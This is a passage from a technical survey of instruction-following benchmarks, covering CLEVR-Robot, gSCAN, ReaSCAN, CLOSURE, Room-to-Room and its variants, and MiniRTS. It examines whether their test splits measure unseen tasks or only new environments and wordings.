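| Reads the sentence | 21.50 | 21.49 | 20.09 | 8.13 |
| Non-compositional code | 6.26 | 5.78 | 7.54 | 0.76 |
| Random pushes | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

These figures are counts of completed instructions, not success rates. The agent gets a new instruction whenever it completes one, so a high count requires speed as well as success. Each average comes from only 20 episodes, but the difference between 20.09 and 8.13 is too large for the small sample to matter much.

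Jiang and colleagues measure the drop as a proportion:

$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{\text{test score}}{\text{training score}}.$$

For the "red" split, this gives $1 - 8.13/20.09 \approx 0.595$ with sentences and $1 - 0.76/7.54 \approx 0.899$ with the non-compositional code. Kirk and colleagues instead subtract the test score from the training score, which reverses the order. The agent that reads sentences then has the larger gap, 11.96 instructions against 6.78, because its training score was higher. The test scores are easier to interpret. The agent that read sentences completed about eight instructions of a kind missing from training, while the agent with the code completed fewer than one.

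The test is zero-shot only if relabelling never used the test instructions. The red ball is always in the scene, so stray pushes must often have made statements about it true. If the method had stored those statements, the agent would have been rewarded in training for following test instructions. Jiang and colleagues write that the training and test sets were disjoint, but the pseudocode in their appendix stores every statement that comes true and has no step to remove test instructions. The pseudocode describes the method in general, so they may have applied a filter without mentioning it. The scores suggest they did, since there would be no obvious reason for one agent to lose 60% of its score and the other 90% if both had trained on the "red" instructions. The random split doesn't show whether test instructions leaked into training, because its scores would be equal either way.

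Even without a leak, many of the test goals were probably not new. For example, "There is a red sphere; are there any blue balls behind it?" belongs in the test, but "There is a blue ball; are there any red spheres in front of it?" can be in training because "red" comes in the second half. CLEVR-Robot uses the distance and angle between two balls to decide whether one is behind the other, so both statements are true in exactly the same scenes. An agent that had practised the training version would already know how to produce the arrangement. The split therefore largely holds out a wording, with "red" in the first half of the sentence, rather than a task.

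### Why the 2020 table has a tilde

HAL was mainly meant to carry out longer tasks, and Jiang and colleagues held nothing out for these tasks. In the standard version, the high-level policy had to either satisfy ten constraints at once, line the balls up by colour, or gather four balls around a fifth. Only six of the ten constraints are distinct, since the list includes equivalent pairs such as "green ball to the right of red ball" and "red ball to the left of green ball". Three more tasks used a mixture of shapes. The reward was −10 at every step until all the conditions held, and then 0.

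HAL learned all three standard tasks. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent without the two levels learned two of them, and none when it had to work from images. Two other hierarchical methods failed to learn a reasonable policy for any of the tasks. These results are good evidence that instructions are a useful way to break up a long task. But each high-level policy was trained with reward on the same task it was tested on, so only the starting positions were new. The only evidence about unseen tasks comes from one split of short instructions about pairs of balls. The tilde in Chen and colleagues' table is therefore a fair summary, and a plain "Yes" would be too generous because many of those goals may have had a mirror image in training.

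### Systematic splits in gSCAN and ReaSCAN

The grid-world benchmarks gSCAN and ReaSCAN mainly test models on systematic splits, which keep certain pairs out of training, such as a verb with an adverb or a colour with a shape. Both derive from SCAN, a text-only benchmark in which a model turns a command such as "walk twice and jump thrice" into a sequence of actions. Ruis and colleagues created gSCAN in 2020 by pairing commands such as "walk to the red square cautiously" with a grid of coloured shapes. The model sees both, then produces the entire sequence of moves without feedback. It learns by imitation, and a test example counts as correct only if every move matches the reference sequence.

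Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) found in *ReaSCAN* that many gSCAN test examples can be solved without the combination they are supposed to test. In the split that keeps the phrase "yellow square" out of training, a model needs both words to find the target in only 62.7% of examples. In the rest, one word is enough, such as when the grid has only one yellow object. Word order is also irrelevant in gSCAN, since the words in "walk to the red square cautiously" have only one possible meaning in any order. Word order does matter in CLEVR-Robot, where "red behind blue" and "blue behind red" use the same words to describe different arrangements. When Jiang and colleagues gave an agent the words of each instruction without their order, its performance levelled off at about eight instructions per episode.

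ReaSCAN has longer commands, which describe the target by its relation to other objects. For example, the agent may have to push the square in the same row as one object and the same column as another. A program generates the commands from a vocabulary of only 35 words. Wu and colleagues placed decoys in each grid so that a model that misreads one word or skips a clause will probably go to the wrong object. The main training set has 539,722 command-grid pairs.

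On commands with two relative clauses, the simpler of the two networks got 52.8% right with the decoys and 89.8% with randomly chosen objects, although the commands had the same form and the split was random in both cases. The network therefore didn't need much of the skill that the 89.8% seems to demonstrate to solve the easier grids.

The table has the results (%) of the simpler network, M-LSTM, and of GCN-LSTM, which represents the scene as a graph of related objects and was the best model on gSCAN at the time:

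| What training leaves out | M-LSTM | GCN-LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 79.0 | 99.0 |
| The phrase "yellow square" | 50.4 | 92.3 |
| Red squares as targets, and the phrase "red square" | 14.7 | 42.1 |
| The phrase "small cylinder" | 51.0 | 87.5 |
| Certain pairs of objects in one command | 52.2 | 69.7 |
| "Same size as" together with "inside of" | 39.4 | 52.8 |
| Commands with three clauses joined by "and" | 49.7 | 57.0 |
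| A clause inside another clause | 25.7 | 22.1 |

GCN-LSTM scores 92.3% on the yellow-square split but 42.1% on the red-square split, although the two look almost identical. For yellow squares, Wu and colleagues removed only the phrase "yellow square" from training. A yellow square could still be the target under another description, such as "the square", so reaching one need not be new. Red squares were never targets in training, so reaching one is an unseen task. They did appear in the background of 266,164 training examples, where the correct move was always to go somewhere else. A network could easily learn from this to avoid red squares, which may make the task harder than its novelty alone would.

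The clause splits are even harder. GCN-LSTM was nearly perfect on two clauses joined by "and", but it failed on most commands with one clause inside another, even though all the words had appeared in training. Both networks are small and date from 2021 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

*A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that its model, MIRAGE, reached 99.6% accuracy on SCAN. MIRAGE was trained on randomly generated grammars and was given a specification of SCAN's grammar for the test, which is a considerable help. SCAN is also text-only, so the model didn't have to find anything in a scene, and its score doesn't show how well it would do on gSCAN.

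A model that mastered gSCAN and ReaSCAN would still have shown little ability to plan. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (2026) points out that once a model has found the target, it can usually read the route off the grid. The difficulty is mostly working out which object the command refers to. CLEVR-Robot's sorting tasks require more planning, since moving one ball can undo an arrangement the agent has already made, but they have no systematic split.

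### New questions about familiar pictures

CLOSURE, by Bahdanau and colleagues, has no agent and tests only whether a model understands new combinations of phrases. It keeps the same kind of picture as CLEVR but changes the questions. CLEVR's own generalisation test, CoGenT, changes the pictures instead. It limits cubes and cylinders to different sets of colours in training, then swaps the two sets in the test.

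CLEVR's questions can identify an object by its position ("left of the ball") or by a shared property ("the same size as the ball"), but the property phrases occur in fewer kinds of sentence. CLOSURE has seven tests that put property phrases where CLEVR uses only position phrases. One question asks whether anything is behind "the cube that is the same color as the ball". Each test has 3,600 questions, and all their phrases appear in the training data.

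The table shows accuracies (%) for three models that score between about 97% and 99.8% on ordinary CLEVR questions. FiLM is the technique from the BabyAI baseline, applied here to questions about an image. MAC answers through a series of attention steps. NS-VQA translates the question into a program and runs it on a list of the objects in the picture. The last column shows MAC's accuracy after further training on 36 examples of each type.

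| New combination | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA | MAC, 36 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position phrase inside a property phrase | 93.4 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| Property phrase inside a position phrase | 62.0 | 76.8 | 97.3 | 95.6 |
| Comparison with a property phrase | 66.2 | 65.3 | 96.1 | 80.7 |
| Comparison with property and position phrases | 65.8 | 66.2 | 95.4 | 83.3 |
| "Or" with a property phrase | 34.4 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 91.3 |
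| "Or" with property and position phrases | 35.2 | 70.4 | 50.4 | 88.4 |
| "And" with property and position phrases | 41.4 | 63.7 | 33.3 | 93.0 |

The questions in the first four rows have yes-or-no answers, so a model would get about half of them right by guessing. FiLM and MAC's scores of around 66% on the comparisons are therefore quite poor.

NS-VQA learns only to translate questions into programs, so its low scores on "and" and "or" questions must come from mistranslation. Bahdanau and colleagues confirmed that translation is a weak point by testing another design, Vector-NMN, which builds a network out of modules according to a program. It scored 32.5% on the "and" questions with translated programs and 86.3% when given the correct ones. An instruction-following agent can likewise fail because it misunderstands a new sentence or because it can't do what the sentence asks, and a success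 rate alone doesn't distinguish the two.

The last column is not a zero-shot result, because the model had trained on the new combinations. Training on just 252 new questions, repeated many times among the original CLEVR data, raised MAC's score on "and" questions by 29 points.

### CLEVR-Robot in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers kept CLEVR-Robot but changed what they held out. *Language Control Diffusion* (2022) uses 80 goals and 18 sentence templates, which make 1,440 instructions. Half of these are for training, and they appear to cover every goal, so the other half tests new wording rather than unseen tasks.

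*ImagineBench* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) holds out a different kind of goal. Its recorded data consist of 100,000 episodes in which an expert policy moves one ball relative to another. The hard test tasks include gathering all the balls together and arranging them in a line or a circle. These tasks differ from the recorded data much more than a new colour combination would, and are much closer to what most people would call a new task.

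Pang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the recorded episodes, then used it to generate episodes for the new tasks, including 1,680 for the hard ones. They trained the agents on both the recorded and the generated episodes. A generated episode is a kind of demonstration, so the policy itself is not strictly zero-shot. The language model and policy together are zero-shot, at least with respect to the environment, because neither had a real episode or reward for the new tasks. Across all the benchmark's environments, which also include robot arms and a version of BabyAI, the success rate on the hard tasks was 35.4%, compared with 64.4% for training on real episodes of them.

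*LaGO* (Liu, Huang and Wu, 2026) uses the same difficulty levels but a different procedure. It fine-tunes a language model on the recorded episodes and uses the model's suggested actions to guide a smaller policy through 1.5 million steps of reinforcement learning. The guidance raised success from 23.0% to 41.3% on the recorded tasks and from 0.7% to 14.0% on the hard tasks, but made almost no difference on the easy new tasks (13.8% and 14.8%).

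Liu and colleagues call the easy and hard tasks unseen because they are missing from the recorded data. But the comparison agent had no recorded data and didn't read instructions, so its 13.8% on the easy tasks can only have come from practising them for reward. The guided policy practised the same way. By the definition used here, its 14.0% measures how well an agent learns a difficult task with some help, and is little evidence of whether it could do the task from the instruction alone.

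## Room-to-Room, human directions followed in unseen buildings

Room-to-Room uses photographs of real buildings instead of simple shapes, and people wrote all of its instructions. The agent starts somewhere in a building, reads directions such as "Go past the bathroom and stop next to the bed", and has to walk there. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) released it as the first benchmark for following written directions through real buildings the agent has never entered.

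### Buildings, routes and directions

The photographs come from Matterport3D, a collection of scans of 90 buildings, including houses, hotels, offices and churches. They form 10,800 panoramic views, taken from about the height of a standing person and spaced 2.25 metres apart on average. Anderson and colleagues linked neighbouring views wherever a robot could move straight from one to the other. The agent travels along these links, and a typical view has four. The agent therefore never has to steer around obstacles such as chairs, and it can stop only at the camera positions.

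Each route in Room-to-Room is the shortest path between a start and a goal, usually in different rooms. Every route is at least 5 metres long and has four to six links. There are 7,189 routes, with an average length of 10 metres. Over 400 crowd workers viewed them in a simulator and wrote directions that would let "a smart robot" find the goal. Each route has three sets of directions, for a total of 21,567. They average 29 words and use about 3,100 different words, of which only about 1,200 occur five times or more. The level of detail varies a lot. For one route, a worker gave the number of the office at the end, while another just wrote to turn left and go into the first room on the left.

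An episode is a success if the agent stops within 3 metres of the goal, which allows an error of roughly one viewpoint. The agent has to decide when to stop, so walking past the goal counts as a failure.

| Part | Buildings | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 61 | 14,025 |
| Seen validation | From the same 61 | 1,020 |
| Unseen validation | 11 others | 2,349 |
| Test | 18 others | 4,173 |

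Anderson and colleagues kept the goal locations of the test secret. Researchers upload their agents' routes to a server, which scores them.

### New buildings, same kind of task

The "Yes" that Chen and colleagues gave Room-to-Room in their 2020 table is defensible, because the building, the route and the instruction are all new in the test. The test also contains more that is new than a reshuffled grid world does, since nearly every mug and wallpaper in the photographs is unique and the workers who wrote the instructions could mention whatever they saw. One instruction ends with "Wait by the moose antlers hanging on the wall". An agent that follows it without any antlers in its training data has generalized further than one that finds a familiar ball in a new place.

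The test buildings in Room-to-Room are new to the agent, but the kind of request is always the same, and the agent has already practised leaving rooms, turning, passing furniture and stopping thousands of times. Some test directions may mention a landmark that is new to the agent, but only by chance, and the success rate combines these cases with directions that mention only doors and stairs.

Room-to-Room is designed to test agents in unseen environments, and it tests unseen tasks only by chance. The same distinction between new environments and new tasks applies to the unseen environment in CALVIN, a robot-arm benchmark.

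### How the gap closed

The original agent was a recurrent network that read the directions and then chose one action at a time from what its camera showed. Anderson and colleagues trained it in two ways. In the first, the agent always followed the correct route and learned to predict the next step. In the second, it took its own steps, often wrong ones, and learned which action would lead to the goal from wherever it was. The second method had a success rate of 38.6% in familiar buildings and 21.8% in unseen ones, compared with 27.1% and 19.6% for the first.

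The better agent scored 20.4% on the test set. A walker that picked a random direction and took five steps forward scored 13.2%, and people scored 86.4%. With more training, the agent kept improving in its training buildings, but its score in unseen buildings soon levelled off. Anderson and colleagues suspected that the agent had learned links between words and images that were specific to its training buildings.

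The table gives the success rates (%) since then. The results up to 2020 come from *Active Visual Information Gathering for Vision-Language Navigation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which also presents an agent that looks down uncertain corridors before choosing one. Li and Bansal (2023) present VLN-SIG, which learns to predict what the next view will contain, in *Improving Vision-and-Language Navigation by Generating Future-View Image Semantics*. SRDF and the ScaleVLN figures come from *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (2026) describes VLN-AIEP, an agent that tracks how much of the instruction it has already carried out.

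| Agent | Year | Seen buildings | Unseen buildings | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 2017 | 38.6 | 21.8 | 20.4 |
| Speaker-Follower | 2018 | 66 | 36 | 35 |
| EnvDrop | 2019 | 62 | 52 | 51 |
| Agent that looks ahead | 2020 | 70 | 58 | 60 |
| VLN-SIG | 2023 | – | 72 | 72 |
| ScaleVLN | 2023 | – | 81 | 80 |
| SRDF | 2024 | – | 86 | 85 |
| VLN-AIEP | 2026 | 81 | 77 | 74 |
| People | 2017 | – | – | 86.4 |

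The gap between scores in seen and unseen buildings first grew from 17 points to 30. Speaker-Follower trained on extra instructions that a second network wrote for more routes, but these routes ran through the same 61 buildings, so the instructions mostly helped in those buildings. EnvDrop also used generated instructions, but it blanked out some visual features throughout a building to make it look like a new one. It scored 4 points lower than Speaker-Follower in seen buildings and 16 points higher in unseen ones. This supports the suspicion that earlier agents had learned their training buildings too closely.

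Later gains came largely from more buildings and better generated directions. ScaleVLN added 4.9 million instructions, mostly for another collection of scanned homes. But an agent trained only on ScaleVLN's instructions, from 800 buildings, reached 63.9% in unseen buildings, lower than the 65.9% reached by one trained only on the 14,000 human instructions from 61 buildings. ScaleVLN's generated instructions use only 172 different words.

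SRDF improves generated directions by having two models check each other. A writing model learns from the human instructions to write directions for a route, and a navigator then tries to follow them. If the navigator walks the original route, the directions were probably accurate, and the system keeps them. The system retrains the writing model on the best directions, the writing model rewrites the rest, and the navigator trains on the improved set. After three rounds, the set contained 20 million instructions for 860 buildings and used over 10,000 different words. The navigator's success rate in unseen buildings was 78.6% before the first round and rose to 82.4%, 83.6% and 84.4% after successive rounds. Further tuning raised it to 86%.

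SRDF also overtook people on a score that takes the length of the walk into account. Success weighted by path length (SPL) is

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{d_i}{\max(p_i, d_i)},$$

where $S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, $d_i$ is the shortest distance to the goal and $p_i$ is the distance walked. SRDF scored 78% on the test set and people 76%. People took longer routes, 11.9 metres on average when the shortest averaged 9.9, so this lead reflects efficiency more than understanding.

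The human success rate is an estimate from crowd workers who followed 1,390 of the test instructions. Some of their failures were due to directions that confuse left and right, so a score in the high eighties may be close to the highest these directions allow. Three agents from 2026 still score below SRDF in unseen buildings, namely VLN-AIEP (77%), the agent in *P³Nav* (76%) and NavGRPO (81.9%).

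Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation*, built NavGRPO by training ScaleVLN's agent further with reinforcement learning. During this training, the agent tries eight routes for each instruction and learns by comparing them. They also tested recovery from a bad start by forcing each agent, for its first three steps, to take the action it had given the lowest probability. ScaleVLN's success rate fell from 79.4% to 74.2% and NavGRPO's from 81.9% to 75.4%. Both agents must be able to recover, since directions that begin "turn left" no longer fit after three steps the wrong way. The main difference was in efficiency, measured by SPL, which fell by 22 points for ScaleVLN and 10 for NavGRPO because ScaleVLN made longer detours.

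### Directions that an agent could do without

The experiments by Thomason and colleagues described in the first section showed that the original agent hardly needed directions in familiar buildings but did need them in unseen ones. Holding out buildings therefore has a second benefit, because an agent can't rely on its memory of where routes usually lead. An agent that reaches 80% in a new building must be using the directions, since it has no other information about where to go.

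An agent may not need all of the directions, however. Every route in Room-to-Room is a shortest path of four to six links, so an agent heading in the right general direction can often keep going straight. *Room-Across-Room* (Ku, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) measured this with a walker that is given the correct first step, then goes straight for the rest of an average-length route. It succeeded in 27.2% of episodes in unseen buildings, compared with 21.8% for the original agent, which had to find the first step itself.

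Ku and colleagues designed Room-Across-Room (RxR) to make such shortcuts less useful. It uses the same 90 buildings, divided in the same way, but 44.5% of its 16,522 routes are not the shortest way to the goal. Route lengths also vary much more, and average 14.9 metres. The same straight-line walker succeeds in only 13.7% of episodes.

RxR has 126,069 instructions, a third each in English, Hindi and Telugu, none of them translated. Speakers of each language described a route aloud as they moved through the simulator, then transcribed their own recordings. Another person then tried to follow each instruction. If that person failed, a second tried, and if both failed, somebody described the route again. The instructions average 78 words, compared with 29 in Room-to-Room, and refer to more objects.

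In Ku and colleagues' study, people reached the goal in 93.9% of episodes in unseen buildings, compared with 86.4% for Room-to-Room. The two figures are not directly comparable because Ku and colleagues kept only the most successful attempts, which removed some of the bad directions that lowered the Room-to-Room score.

They also trained versions of their agent without directions or without images. In unseen buildings, the complete agent succeeded in 22–23% of episodes, depending on the language. The version without images still succeeded in 16–18%, about three quarters of the complete agent's rate, since an agent can follow directions like "turn left" and "go upstairs" to some extent without seeing. Without directions, the rate was 7.8%, about the same as for a random walk. In one of Thomason and colleagues' comparisons on Room-to-Room, removing the images even improved the results. These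 early agents were therefore much better at following turns than at connecting words with what was in front of them.

Another experiment showed how much the style of the directions matters. An agent trained on Room-to-Room scored 36.5% in its unseen buildings but only 14.5% on RxR's English instructions for the same buildings. An agent trained on RxR scored 22.2% on those RxR instructions and 19.2% on Room-to-Room. Different routes and longer sentences can be as much of an obstacle as a new building. Agents trained on a single RxR language scored almost the same in seen buildings (28.8%) as in unseen ones (28.5%), but both scores were low.

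Scores on RxR have risen since, but the gap to human performance remains wider than on Room-to-Room. On the English instructions in unseen buildings, SRDF's navigator reached 78.8% and people reached 90.4%.

### Continuous movement

Room-to-Room's links between views help the agent a lot by showing it where it can walk, and each step takes it about 2 metres to a sensible place to stand. The continuous version, R2R-CE, removes these links and moves the routes into Habitat, a simulator in which the agent can stand anywhere on the floor and bump into things. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) lists 1,839 episodes in the unseen part, in the same 11 buildings.

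This change lowers scores more than moving to new buildings now does. SRDF's navigator fell from 86% to 65% in unseen buildings and ScaleVLN's from 81% to 55%, even though both had extra training for continuous movement. The best result for a trained agent is now 72.1%, from Qwen-RobotNav-8B, a navigation model built on a pretrained vision-language model. Training one model for several kinds of robot may lower its navigation scores. The model in *Qwen-VLA* (2026), which controls robot arms as well as navigating, scored 57.5% on R2R-CE and 59.6% on the continuous version of RxR.

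### Agents with no navigation training

Some recent agents are general-purpose models that read the directions, look at the images and choose where to go without any training on navigation, as far as anyone outside the companies knows. Room-to-Room is a harder kind of test for them than for agents trained on thousands of routes, for which only the building is new. However, the validation routes have been public for years, so some could have been in the pretraining data.

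On the original benchmark, such agents have lagged well behind trained ones. *CMMR-VLN* (2026) reports 52% in unseen buildings with GPT-4o and a memory of past experience, compared with 34% for NavGPT, an earlier agent of this type. The results on R2R-CE have changed much faster. Most of these tests use a fixed sample of 100 of the 1,839 episodes, because running a large model is expensive:

| Agent | Navigation training | Episodes | Success (%) |
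|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | Yes | 1,839 | 72.1 |
| Open-Nav with GPT-4 | No | 100 | 19 |
| Three-Step Nav with GPT-5 | No | 100 | 34 |
| AgenticNav with GPT-5.5 | No | 100 | 55 |
| GPT-6-Astra, camera only | No | 100 | 81.3 |
| GPT-6-Astra with EmbodiedBrain | No | 100 | 81.0 |
| GPT-6-Astra, another set-up | No | 50 | 52 |

Better underlying models account for part of this rise. In *Three-Step Nav* (2026), changing the model but not the planning method raised the success rate from 26% with GPT-4V to 28% with GPT-4o and 34% with GPT-5.

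The 81.3% is from Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*. They gave OpenAI's model only two tools, one that returns the current camera image and one that carries out a list of small movements, such as 25 centimetres forward or a 15-degree turn. The model had no map and no measure of distance. The 81.3% is the average of three runs at the highest reasoning setting. At medium effort, the model scored 75.7%.

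With 100 episodes, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, and repeating the same episodes does little to reduce it. The 9-point lead over the best trained agent is therefore probably real if the sample is as hard as the full set, but nobody has shown that it is. Dai and colleagues say the comparison is not strictly fair.

The model was also inconsistent. Across six runs, three at each setting, it succeeded every time on 62% of the routes, sometimes on 30% and never on 8%. In some failures it followed a plausible but wrong landmark, and in others it reported that it had arrived when it was somewhere else.

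*EmbodiedBrain* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave the same model much more help. The system builds a map from a depth camera. The model can mark places, save pictures and select any point on the map, and a separate controller moves it there. The success rate was 81.0%, practically the same as with the camera alone. It was also 81.0% on 100 English episodes from the continuous version of RxR, while the best trained agent reached 76.5% on the full set.

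*How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026) reports a very different result from a third test, in which GPT-6-Astra completed 26 of 50 episodes, or 52%. These episodes came from the same pool of 100, but their difficulty alone can't explain the gap. Even if the model had completed all of the other 50, its total would have been 76 out of 100, still below 81.3. The difference must come at least partly from how the set-ups presented images and handled actions, from the reasoning setting, or from variation between runs. A single score for GPT-6-Astra on this benchmark therefore means little without a description of the software around it.

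The human score of 86.4%, which looks close to these scores, comes from the original benchmark, where people moved between fixed views. The published comparisons include no equivalent human score for R2R-CE.

### Object categories held out

In object-goal navigation, a related family of benchmarks, the agent is given the name of an object instead of directions, as in "find a chair", and has to search the building for one. The usual versions test in new buildings but keep the same short list of object categories as in training, so they test unseen environments but not unseen tasks. On two of these, based on the Matterport3D and HM3D scans, Du and colleagues report success rates of 51.6% and 81.1% for their system with a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B.

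HM3D-OVON and GOAT-Bench also hold out object categories. An agent trained to find chairs and beds, for example, may have to find a kind of object that was never a goal in training. This meets the definition of an unseen task, but only mildly, because the agent already knows how to search and only the kind of object is new. The unseen part of HM3D-OVON has 3,000 episodes, according to *SpaceVLN* (2026). In GOAT-Bench, the agent has to find several things in a row in the same building, each specified by a category, a description or a picture. It can save time by remembering what it passed earlier.

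On the unseen part of GOAT-Bench, EmbodiedBrain reached 66.5%, ahead of the 62.4% for the best earlier system in Du and colleagues' comparison. But they didn't train the model on any of the categories, so the held-out ones are no newer to it than the rest. The split can show how well a skill transfers only for agents that trained on the other categories, and only if their scores on familiar and held-out categories are reported together.

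## MiniRTS and later strategy games, where the score is who wins

MiniRTS is a small real-time strategy game in which one player writes orders and another carries them out. The score is how often the pair wins, whereas an agent in Room-to-Room succeeds by doing what the directions ask. *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2019) uses the game to test whether an agent plays better if it first puts its plans into words.

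### One person gives orders and another carries them out

In MiniRTS, each side starts with a town hall on a map of 32 by 32 cells and tries to destroy the other's. Peasants mine resources and construct buildings, which produce six kinds of fighting unit. Spearmen are strong against cavalry, cavalry against swordmen, and swordmen against spearmen, so the best army depends on what the opponent has built. Players see only the areas near their own units, and every game has a new random map.

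To collect data, Hu and colleagues had pairs of people play against bots with six scripted strategies. In each pair, an instructor could type any order, pause the game or warn a partner who disobeyed, but couldn't move units. The executor moved the units, and their job was to complete the current order rather than to win. The pairs won 58.6% of their games. An average game lasted 16 minutes and had 14 orders, each taking about seven actions to carry out.

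The dataset has 5,392 games and 76,045 instructions, which use 5,007 distinct words. Some instructions contain quantifiers or conditions, such as "Send all but 1 peasant to mine" and "If attacked retreat south". The paper gives an average instruction length of 9.54 words, which appears to be the average over unique instructions. Dividing the total number of words by the total number of instructions gives 6.4.

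The 50,669 unique instructions, two thirds of the total, contain far fewer different requests. For example, "Build a dragon", "Make a dragon", "Create a dragon", "Build dragon" and "Make dragon" all mean the same thing, and all are among the hundred most common instructions.

### What the models learned and how they scored

Hu and colleagues trained two models on these games by imitation. The instructor model takes the game state as input, determines whether to issue a new order, and in the best version picks one from the 500 orders that people used most often. The executor model then chooses an action for every unit, such as gathering or attacking, and the action's target. It takes the last five orders into account because a unit may still be busy with an earlier one. When the executor received only the current order, the win rate fell from 57.9% to 52.9%.

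One measure of the executor is how well it predicts what people did. For a game state and set of orders $s$, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P_{\text{cont}}(c \mid s) - (1-c)\sum_{u} \log P(a_u \mid s),$$

where $c$ is 1 if every unit simply continues what it was doing, and $a_u$ is the action that the human player chose for unit $u$. A lower value means that the model gave the human actions a higher probability.

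The other measure is the win rate against an agent that imitates human actions without orders. The table compares ways of representing an order and gives the results in per cent. In the first row, the agent without language plays against itself.

| How the executor represents an order | Loss | Wins | Defeats | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No language | 3.15 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 18.1 |
| One-hot: a separate code for each whole order | 3.05 | 49.6 | 37.9 | 12.5 |
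| Bag of words: the sum of its words | 2.89 | 54.2 | 33.9 | 11.9 |
| Words in sequence | 2.88 | 57.9 | 30.5 | 11.7 |

A model that represents each order as a one-hot code can't apply what it learns about "build 2 archers" to "build 3 archers". Representing orders by their words makes this possible, which accounts for most of the improvement in predicting human actions. Including word order improves the predictions almost not at all, although the win rate is 3.7 points higher with it. A bag of words can't distinguish "attack the dragon with the archer" from "attack the archer with the dragon", but archers are the usual defence against dragons, so the first reading is nearly always right.

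A longer list of orders also helped. The same instructor won 47.8% of games when it could choose from 50 orders, 55.4% with 250 and 57.9% with 500. These results are good evidence that language is a useful way for an agent to represent its plans, but much weaker evidence about whether the executor follows its orders.

### Why the 2020 table has a "No"

Chen and colleagues, who adapted the MiniRTS model as a baseline for their crafting game, point out that the original work didn't test zero-shot or few-shot learning. The random maps only change the game's configuration, while its units, rules and aim are the same in training and testing.

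The orders weren't new either. In the games that produced the win rates, the instructor could choose only from the most common human orders, all of which appear in the executor's training data. "Attack" alone occurs 527 times. A win rate of 57.9% therefore doesn't measure how the executor would handle an order it had never received.

The measurements of loss come closer to testing unseen tasks. Hu and colleagues report about 40,000 unique instructions in the training data, so the games they kept for evaluation probably contain thousands of instructions that aren't in it. But they report only one average loss for all instructions, which mixes rare conditional orders with common ones such as "Attack" and "Retreat". They could have tested unseen tasks by, for example, removing every order to attack a tower with catapults from the training data and then checking whether the executor obeyed one.

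Hu and colleagues used a script to check whether new human players followed some orders. When a player was told to "build a barrack", for example, the script verified that the player built one, and people who failed to qualify within five games could not take part. Hu and colleagues report no score from such checks for their models. After watching games, they judged that the executor carries out most orders as a person plausibly would and often builds the right number of units. They also saw it act without instructions, which they attribute partly to human players who did the same and partly to the executor's failure to learn how actions depend on orders.

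This kind of disobedience doesn't necessarily lower the win rate. For instance, the instructor sometimes orders an attack with units it doesn't have, and an executor that ignores the order and keeps mining may do better than one that tries to obey.

### How rewards for winning change the meaning of orders

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, trained the MiniRTS models further with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a defeat or a draw. Against bots similar to those the human pairs had faced, the win rate rose from 30.3% to 65.7%, and to 86.9% with three times as much practice. However, the reward does not require the two models to use words in their ordinary sense, so the meanings of words can change, which is called semantic drift. For example, "swordman" can come to mean "spearman" as long as the pair wins.

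They explain it with a tiny game. The instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". The executor hears the message but doesn't see the shape. Red is correct for the triangle and blue for the square. Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor names the correct button, and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor pushes the button it hears. The pair succeeds if both do this or neither does:

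$$P = \theta_I\theta_E + (1-\theta_I)(1-\theta_E).$$

$P$ is 1 when both probabilities are 1. It is also 1 when both are 0, because an instructor that always names the wrong button and an executor that always does the opposite make a perfect team. Training follows the slopes

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial \theta_I} = 2\theta_E - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial \theta_E} = 2\theta_I - 1.$$

Adding the two shows that $\theta_I + \theta_E$ grows if it starts above 1 and shrinks if it starts below 1. If the executor obeys 70% of the time but the instructor names the correct button only 20% of the time, the sum is 0.9, so training leads to complete disobedience and a perfect score.

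To prevent drift, Jacob and colleagues propose sharing one executor between several instructors with different needs. Suppose a second instructor plays a version where red is correct for the square. If the two instructors start out sending the same messages for the same shapes, their effects on the executor cancel at first, and the instructors then have to adapt to the executor's understanding of the words. Jacob and colleagues proved that in this game an executor that starts out obeying more than half the time will not drift.

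They tested the idea in MiniRTS by changing how much damage each unit does to the others. In variant D, for example, swordmen take over the archers' role as the best defence against dragons. One executor trained only with the original rules, and another trained with the original rules and two variants. Both then played three further variants in which they had never trained, taking orders from instructors that had practised there. The table has the win rates (%) against bots:

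| Variant | One set of rules | One set of rules, three times the practice | Three sets of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 74.8 | 85.9 | 88.3 |
| E | 57.5 | 68.7 | 72.9 |
| F | 73.2 | 83.8 | 87.3 |

The executor with three sets of rules played 15,000 games with each set, or 45,000 in total. It should be compared with the executor in the middle column, which played the same total number of games. In that comparison, varying the rules raises the win rate by 2 to 4 percentage points. Each win rate comes from 2,000 games, so its standard error is about one point.

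Jacob and colleagues also ran a control with random orders. In variant D, the executor with three sets of rules still won 33.2% of its games with a random instructor, compared with 88.3% with the proper one, so the orders clearly matter a great deal. The variants still don't provide unseen tasks. Their rules are new to the executor, but the instructor had already practised them for reward, and it picks from the same 500 orders.

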